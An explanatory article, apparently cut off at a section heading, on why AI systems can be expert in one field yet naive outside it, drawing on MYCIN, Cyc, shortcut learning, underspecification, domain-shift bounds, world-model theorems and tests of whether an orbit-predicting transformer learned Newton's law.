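# Why AI systems can be expert in one domain and naive in others

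## What does it mean for an AI system to be expert in one domain and naive outside it?

Some AI systems match human experts at one task but lack knowledge that almost any adult has. The gap is clearest in specialist systems, which developers build or train mainly for one task or field. It also appears in general-purpose models, such as large language models, which learn from broad data and serve many kinds of task. Computer scientists described the problem well before machine learning became dominant in the field. Their standard example was MYCIN, a program that a Stanford University team wrote in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections.

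### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules drawn from human specialists. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of its makers' book about it, lists 450 rules, about 1,000 further facts in tables and 120 organisms. The program worked backwards from a goal. To decide whether a streptococcus was a likely cause, for example, it found the rules with streptococcus in their conclusions, checked whether their conditions held, and asked the physician for any facts it still needed. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. MYCIN then recommended drugs to cover the most likely and most dangerous organisms.

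In a blind test, specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis higher than those of infectious-disease faculty. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, took ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital and collected ten prescriptions for each. One was MYCIN's, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the others came from five infectious-disease faculty members, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student at Stanford. Eight specialists from other institutions graded the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that a computer had written any. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, 45% for the resident and 30% for the student. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism, while the two best-rated faculty members each failed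 once.

MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings to the top faculty member's 50, on only ten cases, so it is safer to conclude that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The choice of cases matters more here, because every patient had infectious meningitis and every prescriber worked from the same written summary. The test covered only the kind of case MYCIN was designed for, so it could not have revealed failures on other kinds.

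The computer scientist John McCarthy had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) lists the kinds of information MYCIN could hold. The program could represent bacteria, the parts of the body they might infect, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments. It had no concept of a doctor, a hospital, illness or death. Its concept of a patient was limited, since it collected facts about the patient at hand but never compared one patient with another.

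If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, he explained that MYCIN's rules could not represent two processes happening at once. While the antibiotic is working, the damaged intestine is losing fluid, and the loss is likely to be fatal. The rules led from facts about the patient to a treatment but did not predict the treatment's effects, so a doctor could not ask what might happen if he gave penicillin. The physicians who supplied the rules had thought about such effects, but only their conclusions went into the program.

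The advice would not mislead a physician, who would know that the diarrhoea needs treating whatever the antibiotic does and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. McCarthy therefore concluded that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user had some and understood the program's limitations. Nobody tested this condition on hospital wards, because the team dropped its plan to try MYCIN there. The team retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978.

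### Two complaints in the word "brittle"

McCarthy called such programs brittle because they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers originally planned and usually do not recognise their own limitations. The difficulty of extending a program makes work for its developers, but a program that does not indicate its limits is a hazard to its users, even if it would be easy to extend.

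Attempts to extend MYCIN had mixed results. The team began with infections of the blood and later added meningitis. They also removed the medical content and reused the remaining machinery, under the name EMYCIN, for electronics, tax advice, software consulting and other branches of medicine. These were working demonstrations, so the machinery was fairly general. But *Major Lessons* acknowledges that it performed less well outside the limits of its design, because it assumed that the data came from a single point in time and that the possible answers were listed in advance. When a problem required tight control over the order of steps, the team abandoned the approach and built something else.

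MYCIN had one crude check for cases outside its domain, which was to reject words missing from its vocabulary. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the team had finished the program, so a doctor who typed in the name of the new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but the doctor could at least see the need to look elsewhere. However, the check covered only the words a doctor entered, not whether the program was suited to the case. The name of the cholera bacterium was in its vocabulary, so the case went through.

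*Major Lessons from This Work* records a stranger example from McCarthy, who told MYCIN that a patient was male and that a culture came from his amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus. The program accepted this, even though it had a rule that male patients are not pregnant. The team had added that rule to stop the program from asking pointless questions, and evidently nothing connected it to the site of a culture. This fits McCarthy's general criticism that if-then rules embody a fact only as part of a specific procedure. A person who knows that men do not get pregnant can use the fact for any purpose, including spotting a mislabelled sample.

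### A missing skill, a missing concept, a missing warning

Brittleness covers three different gaps, and each calls for a different repair.

A system has a missing skill when it can represent a problem but lacks the rules or the training to solve it. MYCIN at first lacked the rules for meningitis. It could already represent organisms, cultures and drugs, so its team added the skill by writing more rules of the same kind.

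A system that lacks a concept cannot state the fact it needs, and giving it more material of the kind it already has does not help. MYCIN, for example, had no concept of an illness that runs its course during treatment. *Common Sense Reasoning*, the closing part of McCarthy's lecture, gives a second example, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned from experience by adjusting numerical parameters. Some kinds of good play depended on recognising a certain kind of strategic situation, but no setting of the parameters corresponded to that, so more practice would not have helped. McCarthy concluded that a program must be able to represent a change in its behaviour before it can learn it.

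A system that gives no warning when it can't handle a case has a fault in its reporting, because its output looks the same as it does on cases it can handle. For example, MYCIN's advice to treat cholera with two weeks of tetracycline read exactly like its sound advice on meningitis.

A system can have one of these gaps without the other. MYCIN lacked rules for the Legionnaires' bacterium but gave a warning. It lacked the very concept of cholera and gave no warning, which is more dangerous because nothing prompts the user to step in (and users who have come to trust a system may not step in even when something does). Adding a warning can also be easier than adding the missing knowledge. One line of code refusing intestinal infections would have made MYCIN safer to use, even with no knowledge of cholera.

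### Scope, distribution and calibration

The people who wrote MYCIN's rules set its limits. Most later systems learn from examples instead, and two boundaries matter for them. A system's *design scope* is the tasks, inputs and conditions its developers built and tested it for. Its *training distribution* is the range of cases in the data it learned from and how often each kind occurs.

A system's design scope can differ from its training distribution. A modern successor to MYCIN might be intended for all bacterial infections but trained on ten years of records from one Californian hospital. A cholera patient would be within its design scope, but the records may contain no cholera. The patient would then be *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the cases in the training distribution. If the program were then used at a hospital in a region where cholera is common, the whole mix of patients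 would change. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. Even if no individual patient is unusual, a change in the proportions of the same diseases can turn a sensible guess into a poor one.

*Calibration* is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A system that answers 100 questions inside its domain, each at 90% confidence, and gets 90 right is well calibrated there. If it also answers 100 questions from outside the domain, each at 90% confidence, but gets only 55 right, it is overconfident on those questions by 35 percentage points.

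The system is less skilled outside its domain, where its accuracy falls from 90% to 55%. It also gives the user no warning, because it still reports 90% confidence, 35 points above its accuracy. If it had reported 55% confidence on the outside questions, it would have been no more accurate, but the user would have known to check its answers. Pooled figures can hide this gap almost completely. If one question in ten comes from outside the domain, the system gets 810 + 55 = 865 out of 1,000 answers right. A tester who looks only at the total sees 86.5% accuracy at 90% confidence, an overconfidence of 3.5 points, and may well be satisfied.

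MYCIN did attach certainty factors to its conclusions. For evidence e in favour of a hypothesis h, the factor was very roughly (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a laboratory result raises the chance of some organism from 20% to 60%, the factor is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. But the program's makers admitted that the numbers were not really probabilities, because the specialists who supplied them had mixed in how risky it would be to leave an organism untreated. So the factors could not be compared directly with a success rate as in the example above. They also applied only to candidates on MYCIN's list, and none measured whether the case belonged in the program at all.

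### Cyc and the common-sense cure

The most ambitious attempt to fix brittleness in the 1980s was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's complaint and suggested that people do not fail in the same way because they fall back on increasingly general knowledge when their specialist knowledge does not apply. Expert systems had no such general knowledge, so Lenat's team proposed to write all of it down by hand in a form that a program could use.

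They illustrated the problem with a medical rule: if a doctor asks a patient in an interview whether he has some symptom, and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has it. The rule looks sensible only because the reader already knows about doctors, patients and interviews. An expert system processes the terms as arbitrary labels, so the rule could just as well be written as "if F083(A,B,C) gives D, then F002(B,C) holds." The rule goes wrong when patients lie, and to fix it a programmer would have to list everything they might lie about.

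In Cyc, the person entering the rule would have to categorize an interview question, and would put it under querying. Querying is a form of communicating, and it draws on memory. Under these general entries, the listener must understand the message, the speaker must want to convey it, and the memory must be accurate. Cyc could then negate each condition to produce exceptions that nobody had typed in, such as that the patient misunderstood the question or did not want to tell the doctor the true answer.

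Lenat's team planned to encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the unstated common sense needed to understand each one. Ten to fifty people would then add the remaining 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing the most similar existing entry. The team allowed about a decade for the project and said they would judge the result partly by how much it improved the expert systems connected to it.

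Lenat (1995) recalled starting Cyc with "little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try". According to the abstract of his article, *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, the project had by then taken a person-century of work and produced about a million hand-made axioms. Work continued for decades, and Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) reports tens of millions of rules. Cyc did find some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, for which the developers still had to add new information to the knowledge base and build a new interface.

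In *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary for the project, Liu estimates that Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence that it achieved general intelligence. He adds that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. Lenat had predicted that Cyc, once it held enough knowledge, would start learning for itself by reading text and running its own experiments. In passages that Tsai (2025) reproduces in *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu reports that this breakthrough never came.

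That counts heavily against entering common sense by hand, but much less against Lenat's premise that programs need a great deal of it. Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agreed with that premise in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. Large language models have picked up a vast amount of everyday knowledge from text, though their abilities are also uneven, in different ways.

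It is less clear whether more knowledge would also supply the missing warning. *Common Sense Reasoning – From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant*, a later paper on the project, observes that expert systems have no understanding of "the extent of their own knowledge", but attributes their brittleness mainly to a lack of common sense. This explanation is only partly convincing. A program that contains the fact that inanimate objects do not get diseases can reject one kind of absurd question, but it needs another fact to reject the next kind. However many facts it contains, its knowledge still has limits that it must somehow detect.

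### Human experts are uneven too

An expert on meningitis may know nothing about tax law, and nobody considers this a defect. Experts' performance varies even within their own field. In the MYCIN trial, five Stanford faculty members each wrote prescriptions, of which between 42.5% and 62.5% were acceptable, depending on the person. Doctors deal with gaps in their knowledge by referring patients to other doctors, which requires knowing who knows what. McCarthy thought that an advanced MYCIN might need to infer that a doctor knows about cholera because he specialises in tropical medicine.

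Physicians also misjudge their limits, sometimes badly. But a physician who has never treated cholera still knows that people die of illnesses and that two weeks is a long time to be losing fluid, which is enough to see that the tetracycline advice is incomplete. MYCIN lacked this ordinary knowledge and had no way to refer the case. McCarthy considered it an open question whether MYCIN needed either, since the physician was there to supply the common sense. He told a questioner at the lecture that programs could do many useful things without common sense, citing MYCIN and the chess programs of the day.

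## Why does training for one task leave other things unlearned?

When a system learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules like MYCIN's, nobody decides what it will leave out. Its gaps come from training, which adjusts the model until it makes few errors on one task, without directly optimizing it for anything else.

### What training measures

To train a model to diagnose scans, developers collect scans with known diagnoses. A training algorithm runs the model on them, calculates a loss (a number for how wrong the answers were) and adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the average loss. After many thousands of rounds, the developers test the model on scans they randomly set aside at the start. These come from the same source as the training scans, so a high score is evidence only that the model will do well on average on further scans of the same kinds in the same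 proportions.

The score is an average, so rare cases barely affect it. If a condition appears in one scan in 10,000, a model that gets every such scan wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate. The score also depends only on the answers, so two models that give the same answer on every scan in the collection get the same score, even though they may give opposite answers on a scan from another hospital.

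A model may still learn things its task doesn't require, by chance or as a by-product of learning something useful. But a good score on the task is no evidence that it did.

### Many models with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. Its simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D individually.

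Suppose an epidemic initially grows at a rate of 0.1 per day. An infectious period (D) of ten days with a transmission rate (β) of 0.2 per day fits the data, since 0.2 − 1/10 = 0.1. An infectious period of two days with β = 0.6 fits equally well, since 0.6 − 1/2 = 0.1. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and only about 1.5% in the second. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program happened to start.

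In their main experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They varied only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On held-out photographs, the copies scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the clean photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

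The seed explains the spread between copies, but not the 56-point fall they all shared. Other kinds of damage produced much less spread. With altered brightness, for example, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. However, changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of tied models, so the experiment probably understates how much those models can differ.

In a medical test from the same paper, the team trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease on images from four types of camera. They also measured each copy's calibration, or how well its confidence matched its accuracy. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on all four types but clearly different calibration on a fifth type absent from the training data. A hospital using the fifth type could not have told from the usual test which copy to trust.

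Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two different rules classify every training string the same way. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it has opened. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on held-out strings of the same kind as the training strings.

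The team then tested the models on strings with matching counts but faulty nesting. Most models fell into two clusters, one that counted and one that checked the nesting. A small third cluster classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. That rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these models could not have been using it on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that later training had suppressed it only where it failed on the training data.

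Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on their other settings and the random seed. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that people often expect to favour simple solutions, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but one- and three-layer networks towards counting. Asking which rule is simpler is therefore a poor way to predict which one a network will learn. A model's attention patterns on familiar strings were more helpful, since they usually revealed which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones.

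Seeds sometimes matter less than this. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tests how well language models trained with three different seeds tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061, with a median of 0.020. Constructions with larger gaps also tended to have lower accuracy. One would expect this if seeds matter mainly where the training text leaves it unclear which sentences are grammatical.

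Developers who train many copies of a model and keep whichever does best on a harder test may pick one that was just lucky on the images in that test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a computer can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a model's answer. It then checks whether copies trained with different random seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another. The correlation was strong for handwritten digits but fell as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars.

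### Why the easy feature tends to win

Every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some explanations over others when several fit the data equally well. This bias comes from the design of the network and the training algorithm. It often favours a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels to tell them apart, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when location no longer distinguished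 stars from moons.

Location was easier for this network to learn than shape because each pixel had its own connections. The network could use those connections to learn which corners contain white pixels, but to recognise a star anywhere in the picture, it would have had to learn the shape separately for each position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. It would therefore have learned something different from the same pictures.

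They also reported that image classifiers rely strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape, and so classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the evidence for this. The original experiment combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and recorded which object the network named. But the texture also filled the background, so it took up more of the image, and the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes.

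Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away much of the texture, but only 28% when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the shuffling, and the same network with a modern training recipe kept 62%. They mostly chose images that a ResNet-50 already classified confidently, so these figures are for fairly easy pictures. Still, the results suggest that the older networks did depend on a narrow cue, that researchers had misidentified it, and that better training removes much of the dependence.

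A network can also learn both a shortcut and the intended feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports this for synthetic tasks that were simple enough. The network makes mistakes when the two conflict and it follows the shortcut.

### A scanner mark that predicts the diagnosis

Suppose one scanner at a hospital leaves a small mark on its images, and staff usually send sicker patients to that scanner. The mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases, while a real sign of the lesion, visible in the tissue, matches it in 85%. At a second hospital, the mark is unrelated to illness and matches the diagnosis in only 50% of cases, while the lesion sign still matches it in 85%.

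A classifier that picks the better single feature will pick the mark. It scores 95% in testing at the first hospital and 50% at the second, which is no better than chance. A classifier based on the lesion sign would have scored 85% at both hospitals, but the developers would have discarded it because it scored ten points lower at the first.

Letting the classifier use both features does not help. Suppose half the patients are ill and the two features err independently. At the first hospital the features disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the mark is right in 77% of those, so the most accurate policy is to follow the mark every time. The lesion sign affects only the classifier's stated confidence, which should be 99% when the features agree and 77% when they disagree. At the second hospital the features disagree in half of all cases. The classifier still reports 77% confidence in those cases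 but is right only 15% of the time.

Retraining with new seeds would not help either, because the mark is the better predictor in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. If the mark had agreed with the label in 85% of cases, as the lesion sign did, the two features would have predicted equally well, and the seed or the network's inductive bias would have determined which one the network relied on.

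This distinction affects how to define a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none in use. The scanner mark fits this definition, but the location of the stars and moons does not, because shape alone already determined the answer, so location added nothing. A developer who screened for spurious features by this definition would catch the mark but could miss the location shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated.

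More varied training data would fix the scanner problem. If a share q of the training scans came from the second hospital, the mark would agree with the diagnosis in 0.95 − 0.45q of cases. That drops below the lesion sign's 0.85 once q exceeds about 22%. With a smaller share, a single-feature classifier would still rely on the mark. The developers must also know which hospitals differ in ways that matter. Geirhos and colleagues warn that even very large datasets contain many shortcuts.

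### A limit on error in a new domain

Learning theory offers a limit on how badly a classifier can do after such a move. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers that answer yes or no. For any classifier h that the learner could have chosen,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here S is the source domain, where training took place, and T is the target domain, where people will use the classifier. The terms are:

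- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates in the two domains.
- d(S, T) measures how different the domains look to this kind of learner. Take any two classifiers it could have chosen and compare how often they disagree in S with how often they disagree in T. The divergence d is twice the largest such difference.
- λ is the error in S plus the error in T of the one classifier that does best on both together.

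To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that does best on both domains together. In the target domain, h is wrong no more often than h* is wrong plus how often the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often there than in the source domain. In the source domain, they disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates there. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

In practice one estimates d from samples, which adds the term 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) to the bound. This term shrinks as m, the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, grows. It also depends on v, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of classifiers is, and on δ, the chance that the bound fails.

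A developer can estimate d without any diagnoses by training a classifier to tell scans from the two hospitals apart. The better it does, the larger the divergence. But calculating λ would require correct diagnoses from both hospitals, which a developer moving to a new hospital usually lacks. If λ is large, no available classifier works well at both hospitals, so training on source data alone is unlikely to produce one that works at the new hospital.

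The scanner example shows how little the bound may help in choosing a classifier. Suppose the learner can follow either the mark or the lesion sign. The two rules disagree in 18.5% of cases at the first hospital and 50% at the second, so ½ d is 31.5 percentage points. The lesion sign has the lowest combined error, 15% at each hospital, so λ is 30 points. The bound is therefore lower for the mark (5 + 31.5 + 30 = 66.5%) than for the lesion sign (15 + 31.5 + 30 = 76.5%), even though the mark's true error at the second hospital is 50% and the lesion sign's is 15%.

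Both bounds hold, but they rank the rules in the wrong order. The divergence and λ are the same for every classifier in the class, so the bounds differ only in source error, which is lower for the rule based on the mark. The theorem therefore indicates that moving to the target domain is risky, but not which classifier would still work there.

### Models that contain only what planning needs

The examples so far concern classifiers, which only label what they receive. An agent that plans ahead might seem to need a fuller picture of its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. A planning agent of this kind often has an internal model that predicts the next state and the reward for each action. It uses these predictions to calculate the value of each state, which is the total reward it can expect from that state onward.

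Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the model can be wrong about much of the environment and still be perfect for planning. The basic step in calculating values is the Bellman update,

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

where π is the agent's policy for choosing an action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, v assigns a value to each state and γ discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same update in every case.

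Suppose a robot is at a door that opens onto room A or room B with equal probability, and each room is worth 10 points. A model that always predicts room A calculates the door's expected value correctly as 10, so training on values will never reveal that its prediction about the rooms is wrong. If the task then changes so that room A is worth 10 points and room B is worth nothing, the door's true expected value drops to 5, but the model still calculates 10.

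Grimm and colleagues also calculated how quickly extra requirements remove this freedom. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities. If a model must give correct updates for every action and for ten independent value functions, up to 36,000 of those probabilities can still vary, according to their formula. The set of allowed models shrinks to the one true model only when the updates must be correct for 100 independent value functions.

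An agent with a single task still learns something about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, which is very little compared with the 39,600 probabilities needed to specify how actions lead from one state to another.

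A model can do its task better by leaving out irrelevant facts. In three small test environments, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the researchers restricted the models' capacity. A system with limited capacity has more of it available for its task if it ignores irrelevant facts, so developers who care only about that task have a reason to prefer the narrower model.

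The drawback appears when the agent considers something unfamiliar. Grimm and colleagues count MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game, as an instance of their principle. Jinke He (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies it had not met in training. The program partly avoids the problem because its search favours moves that its trained policy already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those. This keeps the program strong but steers the search away from situations where the model's errors would show.

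### When an agent has to learn how its environment works

By contrast, other theorems identify conditions under which an agent must learn a *world model*, an internal representation of how a domain works that can serve more than one task. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of distribution shifts, or changes in its environment, must have learned an approximate causal model of which variables influence which others and how strongly.

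The scanner example shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose someone tells the classifier that a share p of the marks are now random. The best policy follows the mark over the lesion sign until p reaches about 22%, and follows the lesion sign after that. An observer who sees where the classifier switches can infer something about how reliable the two features are. Richens and Everitt find many such switching points, for changes to every relevant variable, and reconstruct the causal model from them. If the agent's decisions contain enough information to rebuild the model, the agent must have learned that information.

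The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under all mixtures of *local interventions* on every variable in the environment. A local intervention fixes, shifts or scrambles one variable without regard to the others. The best decision must depend on the distribution, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The decision must not alter the environment, so the theorem covers diagnosis but not treatment. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, but this does not weaken the conclusion, because coping with unknown changes is harder. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack some weak causal links.

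Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced the variety of shifts with a variety of goals. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and with fixed transition probabilities. It sees the full state, and it can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps in sequence. For each such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

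√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to make the agent choose between two goals. One is met if an action has a certain result at most k times in n attempts, and the other is met if the result occurs more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of k at which its choice changes reveals the probability of that result.

If δ = 0.1 and a transition happens half the time, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps. For an agent that can handle only two steps, the limit is 0.75, which allows any estimate from 0 to 1. Even the more capable agent may not learn about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

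The theorem's condition may be stricter than necessary in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the condition, yet the team still recovered accurate transition probabilities on average. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a version that requires only good average performance over a set of test goals, and extended the approach to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state.

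These results do not show that a narrow agent must learn a world model, because they apply only to agents that cope with every shift or master a wide range of goals. A classifier that works at one hospital has not met the first condition, and a program that pursues one goal has not met the second. Richens and colleagues also proved something stronger for agents whose goals all lie one step ahead. Such an agent can act perfectly even though nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy, since the same policy would be best whatever they were. Nayebi's version has the same limit, because no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that are "never tested by the goals".

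The theorems do not show that narrow agents lack world models, either. A system trained on one task may learn more than the task requires, and researchers have looked for such knowledge directly in networks trained on planetary orbits or the board game Othello. The theorems do imply that an agent with a badly wrong model of part of its environment must fail at some goal or under some shift that involves that part. Testing the agent only on its own task may never reveal which goal or shift that is.

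## Does accurate prediction show that a system understands its subject?

Astronomers could predict where the planets would be long before anyone could explain why they move as they do. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which gave very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, which gives the force between two bodies based on their masses and the distance between them. Someone who has only Kepler's ellipses can predict where Mars will be next year but cannot calculate the force on it.

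In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravitation.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that each planet stays where it is.

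Next they fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a small, specific dataset. They used the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. Predicting them then required only the direction of the sun and the inverse square of the distance, but the network's predictions were still poor.

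For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using about 10,000 simulated systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions. Each sample produced a different formula, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance, r.

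As a control, the team used a simple learner that received the true state of each system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). It based each prediction on the two most similar cases it had seen. The same formula search recovered Newton's law from this learner's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That goes a little too far, because all five samples were drawn at random from the same test set. If no short formula fits the predictions, the search for a formula could easily return a different poor fit each time. It is safer to conclude that the predictions don't follow Newton's law or any other simple law.

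The control also had an advantage because it received the masses directly. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the network could learn little about it from positions. The team partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but the search still returned an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

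In a side experiment, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of an orbit and ten force values, without mentioning that the values were forces. The models' predictions for the remaining points were mostly poor. Newton's law of gravitation appears often in the text such models learn from, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. But the experiment covered only five orbits, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

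### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might do badly on it for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. It rests on the idea that a learner with a world model will rely on that model when it has few examples. The researchers invent a task whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, fine-tune the network on a few examples, and look at how it answers the remaining cases. They repeat this with many invented tasks.

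In the board game Othello, for example, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own. Suppose two different sequences of moves, A and B, lead to the same board, and a third, C, leads to a different one. The researchers randomly label every possible board 0 or 1 and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences. If the network relies on the board, it should give A and B the same label in every such task, which the researchers call *respecting state*. It should also give A and C the same label no more often than chance, which they call *distinguishing state*. Both measures are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any boards.

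In symbols, let φ(x) be the state that an input x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the network's prediction for x after fine-tuning on a dataset D. Then

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

where R-IB measures respecting state, D-IB measures distinguishing state, and the probabilities run over random tasks and random pairs of inputs. With coin-flip labels, even a perfect learner gives two different boards the same label half the time, so its raw D-IB is only 0.5. The researchers rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

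Two orbits almost never have exactly the same state, so for orbits the team measured how close the predictions were:

I(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

They compared this with the same quantity for a learner that had access to the true state. If the orbit network relied on masses, positions and velocities, the same pairs would be similar by both measures. Instead, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

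### Different boards, same legal moves

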